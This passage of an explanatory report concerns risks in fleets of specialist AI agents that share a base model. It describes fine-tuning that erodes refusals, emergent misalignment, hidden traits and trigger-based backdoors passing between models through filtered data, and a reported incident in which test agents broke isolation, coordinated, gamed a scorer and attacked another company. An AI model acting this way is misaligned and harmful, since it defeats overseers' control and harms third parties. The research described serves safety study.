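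The last row of the table, also from Fortuna and Bertalanič, is the exception. The five small models were closer in accuracy, and some of their errors cancelled out. But in their larger Fermi study, Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model, gpt-oss-20b. The ten models in the other Fermi experiment did not include gpt-oss-20b. Among mixtures of five models, the average accuracy of the members predicted the result almost perfectly, and the correlation of their errors hardly mattered. Li and colleagues also found that quality mattered more than diversity when combining answers.

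A mix of models may still be better for noticing mistakes. In the Hanabi test, teams that drew on four Claude models made correct judgements 82.6% of the time, against 88.5% for copies of Opus 5.5. But all three observers were wrong 7.5% of the time in the mixed teams and 9.0% of the time in the Opus teams. An operator who sends every disagreement to a person would therefore miss slightly fewer errors with a mixed team, but would have more disagreements to review.

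Buying models from several developers does not guarantee different mistakes. Manrique and colleagues found that models of similar ability gave similar answers, whoever made them. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find models that make different mistakes, an operator has to compare their errors on its own tasks.

### Whether prompts or training make copies fail differently

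Changing models is expensive, so an operator might prefer to make the copies differ. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, does little to improve the team's accuracy. On the Fermi questions, it spread the answers out but changed the team's error by only about 1%. On difficult knowledge and mathematics questions, it lowered ρ without improving the vote, because most of the additional answers were new mistakes.

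Giving agents different instructions may help a little. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent in a mixed team its own method for breaking a problem into parts. The team's error fell by 4.6%, but after correction for the number of methods they tried, the drop could be due to chance. In a small test on one model, skipping the same one of its 28 layers in every copy reduced the team's error by about 11%. The altered model made smaller errors on these questions, but its copies were no more diverse than before, which suggests that changing the model matters more than making its copies disagree.

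Fine-tuning also changes the model, so it might remove some shared errors. An adapter trained on price clauses in contracts should stop making the base model's usual mistakes about them. There is less reason to expect a change on clauses unlike those in its training data, where the adapter may answer as the base model would. The correlations between copies of one model and between separately developed models do not show how strongly the errors of two adapters on the same base would correlate. Subramaniam and colleagues trained copies of a model separately and found that their answers grew less alike during training. This is only indirect evidence about shared errors, because answers can differ more while the errors stay the same.

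A lower ρ would not prove that using both adapters gives the operator a real second opinion, either. An adapter that has lost general skill and answers erratically will also have a lower ρ, because its random errors grow while the shared ones remain. The operator could test the contracts and support adapters on the same few hundred clauses, with several attempts at each, and count the clauses that both usually get wrong. If that count is well below the count for two copies of the better adapter, using both adapters does give a real second opinion.

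## What specialist training does to safety behaviour

An operator might train an adapter on contracts so that an agent reads price clauses better. This training can also change which requests the agent refuses, and sometimes how it behaves on subjects unrelated to contracts.

People disagree about whether specialists are safer than their base model. Some argue that they are safer because their remit is small. A bookkeeping agent that can open invoices and write to one ledger, for example, has few ways to do damage. Others argue that specialist training can make a model less safe. Developers train a model to refuse requests such as help with fraud, usually in one of the last stages before release, and further training can wear this behaviour away.

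Both sides can be right about the same agent, because one is describing its access, which is what the surrounding software allows it to do, and the other its disposition, which is what it tends to do with that access. The operator may give the bookkeeping agent fewer tools than the generalist had, but training may also make the agent more likely to misuse the tools it keeps.

### What restricted tools prevent

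Software enforces the limits on an agent's tools, so those limits hold regardless of how training has changed the weights. The operator can also check them by reading a list, whereas checking a disposition takes many test runs and still leaves doubt about untested cases.

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebDojo, a test with 70 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods and posting offensive messages. There are ten tasks on each of seven imitation websites, including a shop, a forum, a file-sharing site and an email service. Restricting an agent to the email site would limit it to at most ten of the 70 tasks, but it could still send a threatening email, because that takes the same tool as sending a polite one.

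Tool restrictions help less with programming agents. RedCode-Exec, another test that Hahm and colleagues used, includes tasks such as deleting system files and opening unauthorised network ports. The agent does all of these by running code, the one tool a programming agent must have. The operator can run the code in a sealed environment, as the researchers did, but finished software eventually has to run outside it. Tool restrictions also can't stop a support agent from giving a customer dangerous advice, because it needs no tools to do so.

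Limiting an agent's access therefore reduces the number of harmful things it can do, and its disposition determines how readily it does the ones it still can. Hahm and colleagues kept the agents' tools fixed, so their results concern the effects of training rather than access.

### Harmless training, harmful results

The early evidence came from chatbots. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, made it refuse less often, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026). As few as ten deliberately harmful examples broke its safeguards.

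Hahm and colleagues asked whether the same happens to agents. They fine-tuned three open models on records of agents using websites, and the same three plus two commercial models on records of agents solving problems by writing code. The records were ordinary demonstrations of completed tasks, with nothing harmful in them. The table gives the percentages before and after training:

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
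|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
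| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

Harmful completions rose in all eight cases, but refusals fell in only six. The web scores come from 63 of the harmful tasks. Before training, Qwen completed 9 of them, refused 2 and failed at the other 52. Afterwards it completed 36, refused 8 and failed at 19. Qwen completed more harmful tasks because training made it more competent, not because it became less cautious, as it had rarely refused before. The web agents' prompt may have contributed to the low number of refusals before training, because it told them to try their best not to reject the user's demand.

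Llama, by contrast, went from completing 15 harmful tasks, refusing 20 and failing 28 to completing 39, refusing 5 and failing 19. The 24 additional completions correspond to 15 fewer refusals and 9 fewer failures, so most of the increase is associated with reduced caution. The coding results also suggest reduced caution, because Llama completed as many ordinary tasks as before but 23 percentage points more of the harmful ones. However, the ordinary tasks took place in a simulated household, so they may have missed an improvement in the kind of coding that the harmful tasks required.

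An operator who looks only at harmful completions can't tell these two changes apart, although they need different fixes. Examples of refusals might restore Llama's old behaviour, but Qwen has little to restore, so the operator has to add safeguards that the base model never needed.

### The first words of a reply

Hahm and colleagues attribute the lost refusals to a change in how the model begins its replies. All of the original Llama's refusals in the web test began with "I cannot", and 86% of those in the coding test began with "I can't". After training on demonstrations that always carry out the task, the model is likely to begin its reply with an action instead, and it usually continues with that action.

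To test this, they made the software start every reply from the trained Llama agent with "I can't". The agent then refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%, and on ordinary coding tasks from 84.3% to 46.8%. Refusals of harmful coding tasks rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%, so the first words can't be the whole explanation. (The paper gives two baselines for harmful web tasks completed by this agent, 61.9% and 76.2%, so small differences between its experiments mean little.)

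Hahm and colleagues found that the trained agents' internal activations still distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones. Phrases such as "hacking tools" produced high readings, but these no longer led to a refusal. *DataShield* (2026) likewise concludes that fine-tuning on harmless data generally leaves a model's recognition of harm intact but makes it more compliant. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises other researchers' findings that safety training mainly affects the first words of a reply and relatively few weights. If so, an adapter could undo that training without changing much else.

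Hahm and colleagues had a language model propose short statements to place before the agent's reply, scored each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks, and used the best ones to prompt further suggestions. The best statements commit the agent to helping with constructive requests and refusing harmful ones. They raised refusals of harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points on the web and 44.6 in coding, while success on harmless tasks fell by about 1.8 points. Llama's web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when a statement was placed before its reply, compared with 14.3% when an optimised statement was placed at the end of the user's request.

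Results varied widely around these averages. In coding, Llama still refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks and Qwen 29.9%. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests and replies, raised Llama's figure to just 39.1%. Gemini refused 80.8% with the method and WildGuard combined. The method requires few resources and doesn't change the weights, so anyone who copies the weights without the surrounding software gets the unsafe agent.

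### Bad lessons that spread

Narrow training can also make a model harmful even when users don't ask for anything harmful. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. On questions unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or recommended violence as a way to make money.

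*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that helped Betley and colleagues narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Betley and colleagues inferred that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, rather than on the code itself.

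The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but 6% of the time on a set of 48 they had fixed in advance. Another language model graded the answers in both cases.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice that told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to catch by reading through the examples, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning had the same effect when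 it rewarded wrong answers.

Most of this data was artificial, and the results were milder with more realistic data. Training on material written by people produced broad misalignment only when the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat the scoring on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. That last result applies directly to specialists, because an operator who scores bookkeeping unreliably may reward an agent for making the accounts look right.

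### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the base model contains something like a set of characters, learned from the many kinds of people who appear in its training text. Advice that is consistently and competently wrong fits a malicious or reckless character better than a helpful one. The easiest way for training to reproduce that advice is to strengthen such a character, which then also affects the model's answers on other subjects.

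Wang and colleagues looked for such characters by separating GPT-4o's activations into about two million features and comparing them before and after training. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

Nadaf tested the idea on a model with 14 billion weights. He had it read identical replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the two sets of activations gave a few directions that represent the speaker's character, and these were similar across four subjects. Blocking them throughout training on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed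 nothing. Adding them to the untrained model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect support, because a model's activations before fine-tuning helped to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The explanation is not settled. Nadaf studied one model, and in his own fine-tuning runs, models trained on insecure code gave answers no worse than those of models trained on the same code with an educational purpose. The intention argument depends on the first group giving worse answers.

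### Newer models and better controls

Some of these results could reflect the choice of eight questions, or a model that has simply become worse at answering. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with both problems. They trained eight open models on each of 13 bad datasets and asked about 3,200 questions covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. They also measured general ability separately. Their score for each kind of misbehaviour is:

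shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaves on 20% of questions before training and 60% afterwards scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The most and least affected models were:

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in general ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
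| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

The two newest models were the least affected, but neither is clearly immune. Gemma still became considerably more deceptive. A shift of 0.425, the size of its change, would raise a starting rate of 50% to about 71%. Qwen's design may have limited the effect, because the adapters reached its attention weights, which relate one word to another, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Larger models were not clearly less affected than smaller ones. Ministral's loss of general ability may account for part of its score. Every result comes from a single training run.

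Models trained on the same questions with good answers showed almost no shift. This is reassuring because it suggests that emergent misalignment comes from the bad content rather than from narrow training alone. But it seems to conflict with the finding that harmless training weakens refusals, since the eight kinds of misbehaviour included helping with dangerous requests. The training data may explain the difference, as the good answers were careful advice, whereas Hahm and colleagues' agents learned from long records of doing whatever the user asked.

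### Repairs that hide the problem

Adding good examples is the obvious remedy, and it had already protected general skill in *AgentTuning*. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared five safeguards in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, including penalties for drifting too far from a safe model. Mixing in general examples worked best overall, with the examples chosen for the difference between the probabilities that an aligned and a misaligned model assigned them. Good examples can also be added afterwards, and Wang and colleagues found that 200 of them completely suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

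Dubiński and colleagues showed that the usual tests can miss failures in such repairs. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked it to put its answer into a code template, which made the questions look like the training data, the rate was 22.3%. Training on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code worked much better. The rate with the template was then 0.41%, though this was still about ten times the rate without the template.

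This matters more for a specialist than for a chatbot, because nearly everything a specialist reads at work resembles its training data. If some of the contracts in the operator's work log contained deliberately unfair clauses, the contracts agent might answer general safety questions well and misbehave only when drafting contracts, which is its only job. The operator therefore has to test it with the prompts and documents it will receive at work.

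Quick repairs can also be less effective than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from another round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and bad training could misalign the model again.

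Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour expected, so that the model is less likely to adopt it as its default. Dubiński and colleagues found that this greatly reduced misalignment on the usual test questions. However, the misalignment could return when a prompt contained the instruction, or even innocent wording of a similar form, such as calling the model "a maximally truth-seeking AI".

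A developer can instead limit how the weights may change. Domingues and colleagues note that earlier methods of this kind, designed for LoRA adapters, reduced emergent misalignment without removing it. When Nadaf kept the weight updates out of the directions that represent character, the rate of misaligned answers barely changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% without the limit. Blocking the same directions in the activations had worked, but it also removed the behaviour the training was meant to teach. An operator who blocked activations in this way on the contracts adapter might get a safe agent that is no better at contracts.

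A company that trains on its own records may find it simpler to remove the worst examples first. *DataShield* describes a way to find them by measuring how far each example pushes the model's activations towards compliance. This can catch records that look harmless to a person.

### Whether specialists lose dangerous skills too

If narrow training can remove useful skills from a model, it might also remove dangerous ones. A bookkeeping agent that could no longer write malware would be safer than its base model even if it never refused a request.

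The results above give little support for this. Six of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues trained stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores on science questions, school mathematics and following instructions. If training left those skills intact, it probably left most dangerous knowledge intact too. The small Llama 2 model in *AgentTuning* lost far more, but it was tested only on useful skills. Within its own field, an agent becomes more capable of harm after training. One that has become better at keeping accounts, for example, is likely to have become better at falsifying them, and all of Hahm and colleagues' agents completed more harmful tasks after training.

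Ordinary safety tests can't show whether a model fails to give dangerous help because it refuses or because it doesn't know how. Domingues and colleagues found that answers posing chemical, biological or nuclear risks increased less than any other kind of misbehaviour, which fits both explanations. To tell them apart, a tester would have to get the specialist and its base model to attempt the same dangerous tasks without refusing, then compare how well they do.

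## Whether hidden traits pass between agents with a shared base

A specialist often learns from records produced by other agents in its family. The three adapters in AutoAct learned from attempts by their own base model, and an operator could train a new bookkeeping adapter on a year of the old one's work. Research on subliminal learning suggests that if the agent that produced the records has an unwanted trait, the new agent may pick it up even if the operator deletes every record that shows it.

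### Favourite animals in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model by training on data that has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, or some other animal.
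2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Software deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, students of a teacher model that favoured owls mentioned owls over 60% of the time, against about 12% in the comparison. Nature Asia reports that students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

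In one control, the teacher and student had different bases. The preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to the summary in *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). If the numbers had contained a readable message about owls, any capable student should have been able to learn the preference from them.

### One small step from a shared start

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the role of the base. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start with, and Δ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. This change shifts the teacher's outputs on an unrelated task by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight at θ₀. The student now takes one small training step, of size η, to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If training minimises half the squared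 difference between the outputs, its weights change by:

student's step = η JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this by Δ shows how far the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (student's step) = η‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and it moves partly towards that change whenever the change affects the outputs. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small training step, the student's step also makes the student slightly better at whatever the teacher was trained for. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through this case.

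A simple example is a model with two weights whose output is the first weight minus the second. If the teacher's weights change by (2, 1), its output rises by 1. With η = 0.1, a student with the same base that copies this rise changes its weights by (0.1, −0.1). Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product with the teacher's change is still positive, at 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. If a student has a different base and computes the second weight minus the first, the same data changes its weights by (−0.1, 0.1). The dot product is then −0.1, which means this student has moved away from the teacher.

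The guarantee covers only the first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps need not stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the shared start. Even the first step may be too small to affect behaviour.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied the later steps in a small network with ten outputs for the handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher and student started from the same weights. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. Over 100 runs, the student then recognised 55.3% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

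Training the student to match the extra outputs also pushed it very weakly towards recognising digits on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, but it matched the extra outputs as well as before. They trained all the network's weights, so this effect does not depend on adapters.

### Whether adapters cause the effect

In language models, the type of training strongly affects whether a hidden trait transfers. Nief and colleagues trained students from Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists each, using LoRA adapters of different ranks. When the trait was a preference for cats, students named cats in 10.7% of answers at rank 2, 39.0% at rank 8 and 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% before training. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the preference. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

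The effect also depended on the system prompt. One set of students learned from a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". At rank 8, they named wolves 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, 13.0% with an empty prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's usual prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is fragile, but it is less reassuring for a fleet, because agents in one role normally have the same system prompt in training and at work. A test without that prompt could miss the trait.

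Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute the rise and fall with rank. A low-rank adapter needs a larger learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and Nief and colleagues list only one rate for their adapters. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. (They chose the rate that gave the strongest preference, so these figures show how large the effect can be, not how large it would be in ordinary training.)

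The proposed explanation is that restricting how the weights can change, for example with a low-rank adapter, favours simple solutions, and the teacher's preference may be part of a simple way to reproduce the teacher's numbers. With a penalty on large weight changes, a rank-256 adapter acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 one. Training on more distinct number lists also strengthened the effect, and repeating a small set was not a substitute. Full fine-tuning needed orders of magnitude more data than a rank-2 adapter.

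Full fine-tuning, which uses no adapters, has passed on hidden traits in some studies but not others. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students of a teacher model that favoured cats generated cats more often than the original model did. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models of 7 or 8 billion weights.

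Adapters are therefore not strictly necessary for transfer, but they make it much easier. The failures show that training on a related model's output does not always pass on its traits. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a direction for one training step but not a visible change in behaviour. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that the choice of layers also matters, since high-rank adapters passed on more of the preference when they changed only the model's early layers. It leaves open how rank, layers, learning rate and data combine to affect transfer.

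### How much of the base must be shared

Tang and colleagues varied how closely the teacher and student were related. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
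|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, original training data in a different order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. These are small models, and the runs covered many training settings, so the percentages don't estimate how often transfer happens in practice. Every teacher and student in the fleet of 600 would belong in the top row, because all four adapters start from the same finished model.

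### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A one-line prompt can easily produce a preference for owls, and Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues considered the traits they studied simplistic. *Beyond Owls* tests more complicated ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer unrelated instructions, and removed anything about letters or spelling. After a student was trained on 11,000 of these answers, its letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student trained on the base model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%. When both teacher and student used adapters only on the attention weights, the student scored 59.8%.

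A student from a different base, Nemotron, gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on the task, however, raised its score to 80.9%.

Researchers also tested a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. Its three students were trained only on numbers, yet overall they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names (from 15.0% to 38.8% depending on the student) and on none with men's names. Such a backdoor is hard to find because the student behaves normally until someone happens to use the trigger.

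In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on numbers it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat.

Most of these students learned from more than ordinary text. For the chess and main backdoor results, they trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest next tokens, which contain far more information than the token it chose. To pass on the backdoor through text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. The share of prompts with women's names that this student answered in French peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Letter counting did pass through ordinary text, perhaps because the base model already had some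 of the skill.

All the students used adapters, so these results do not contradict Nief and colleagues on full fine-tuning. They show that the effect isn't limited to simple preferences.

### Learning a neighbouring trait

The student may also acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, describe a teacher that liked emerald and a student whose probability of answering "green" grew by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". They measured:

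gain = log(probability after training / probability before training)

The student tends to learn the teacher's trait, but imprecisely. Across 900 cases, each with 30 possible traits, the teacher's own trait gained most in 24.7%, compared with about 3.3% (one in 30) expected by chance. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's in the remaining 75.3%. In 56.4% of all cases, a related trait, such as a similar colour, gained more than the teacher's.

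This is consistent with the earlier experiments, since several traits can become more likely at once, but it suggests that they may have missed some transfer by testing for one exact word. An operator who knows that an old bookkeeping agent rounded invoices in the company's favour should test its student for other kinds of dishonest accounting. This recommendation extrapolates from Zhao and Zhong's study, which covered preferences for things such as colours, cities and animals.

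### Phantom transfer from other model families

Using a teacher from another developer avoids most subliminal learning, but some traits can still pass through its data. Draganov and colleagues (2026) call this phantom transfer. In one example, a teacher that favours the United Kingdom answers ordinary instructions. Filters remove every answer that refers to the country, yet students from other model families still acquire the preference. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference that people and language models can often identify by reading the data. These traces would explain why the student doesn't need the same base model as the teacher.

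Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, looked for a similar effect in agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records of tool use that included harmful actions, such as shutting down another agent's process. Gemini then removed those actions to make a filtered version. Dixit trained adapters for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on each version and on several harmless sets, then placed the agents in a scenario where they could leak confidential information:

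| Training records | Agent leaked information (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 4.6 |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3 |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5 |
| Written by Gemini with harmful actions, which were then removed | 24.6 |
| Written by Gemini with harmful actions | 24.9 |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. The filtered records added 20 points, but Gemini's harmless records added about 11, so much of the increase did not require a harmful teacher. Dixit attributes the other nine points to a disposition spread through the whole record, perhaps in the choice and order of tools. They could also come from odd gaps left by deleting steps, which the harmless records lacked.

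The evidence is narrow. Each rate comes from 1,000 attempts at a single prompt, and the same agents showed no scheming in another set of tests. Dixit used no teacher model from the Llama family, so the experiment can't show whether a shared base would have made the leaking worse.

### When a fleet trains itself

A fleet that learns from its own work log meets several conditions that favour subliminal learning: a shared base, low-rank adapters, matching system prompts and tens of thousands of distinct records. Phantom transfer is also possible because the records contain ordinary readable text. Filtering is still worthwhile because it removes bad examples that the student would otherwise copy directly, including the kind that cause emergent misalignment. But the student may still pick up hidden traits from the filtered records.

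Before using the records, the operator can test the agent that wrote them and discard the whole log if the agent fails. The operator can also have the original base model answer the same requests, train a control adapter on those answers, and compare it with the adapter trained on the agent's records. The control is needed because fine-tuning can shift a model's preferences even when the teacher has none, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found. The comparison would miss a fault that the base model already has, or a backdoor whose trigger nobody tries.

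Altering the records is less dependable. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the subliminal signal, but Dixit reports that phantom transfer survived a full paraphrase. Another approach, liminal training, keeps the student's outputs close to the base model's early in training, then gradually relaxes the restriction. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that liminal training substantially reduced transfer in models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit network it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55.3% to 49.0%. Feng and colleagues' penalties, which also kept students close to their starting point, made transfer stronger.

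Agents can influence each other through messages too, but a message changes only the context of the agent that reads it. If a bookkeeping agent persuades a contracts agent to ignore a rule, the operator can read the exchange and close the session. A trait in the contracts adapter affects all 150 agents that use it, and every new one, until the operator retrains or removes the adapter. Messages can have the same lasting effect if the operator later trains on them.

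## How near-identical agents behave when they can communicate

In July 2026, OpenAI agents were supposed to take a test separately. Instead, they found each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and attacked another company. About 95% of them ran on the same model. The incident left a detailed record of how near-identical agents behave when they can communicate, including whether they act as one agent, a team or separate individuals.

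On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study of the agents carried out for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

### A message board among isolated agents

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help on an internal system that other agents could reach. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

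By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Nearly all ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most had different tasks and compute budgets, so they were not strict copies. Some had the same task and called each other "exact duplicates".

Agents given impossible tasks shared the aim of making the automatic scorer pass them anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

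### How roles arose

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget joined. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The newcomer noticed "too many duplicate efforts" and divided the research among other agents. While it was active, it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when other agents were coordinating the attack. Agents that took its assignments often delegated parts of them, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

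The agents had the same weights, but differences in their circumstances can explain why one led and another followed. The coordinator had plenty of budget left. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for risky experiments, and the coordinator appointed long-running agents to recruit them.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) suggests why such differences matter. It had copies of a model play games with each other, knowing that they were copies. They did well when both gained from making the same choice and badly when they needed different roles, because they reasoned alike and nothing told them who should do what. On the message board, task numbers, budgets and arrival times could settle that. (Results for pairs did not carry over cleanly to teams, so the comparison is loose.)

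The agents also developed rules for shared work. They used words such as HOLD and VETO and named an owner for each shared resource. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a backup announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. The rules failed in other cases, such as when one agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a riskier plan, and when another found its work overwritten despite a HOLD.

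Some conventions spread by imitation. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others working on its task adopted it. Agents elsewhere on the board then copied the format. Identical weights may make agents more likely to invent the same thing, but this convention spread only after other agents had seen it.

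### Giving up a result for the group

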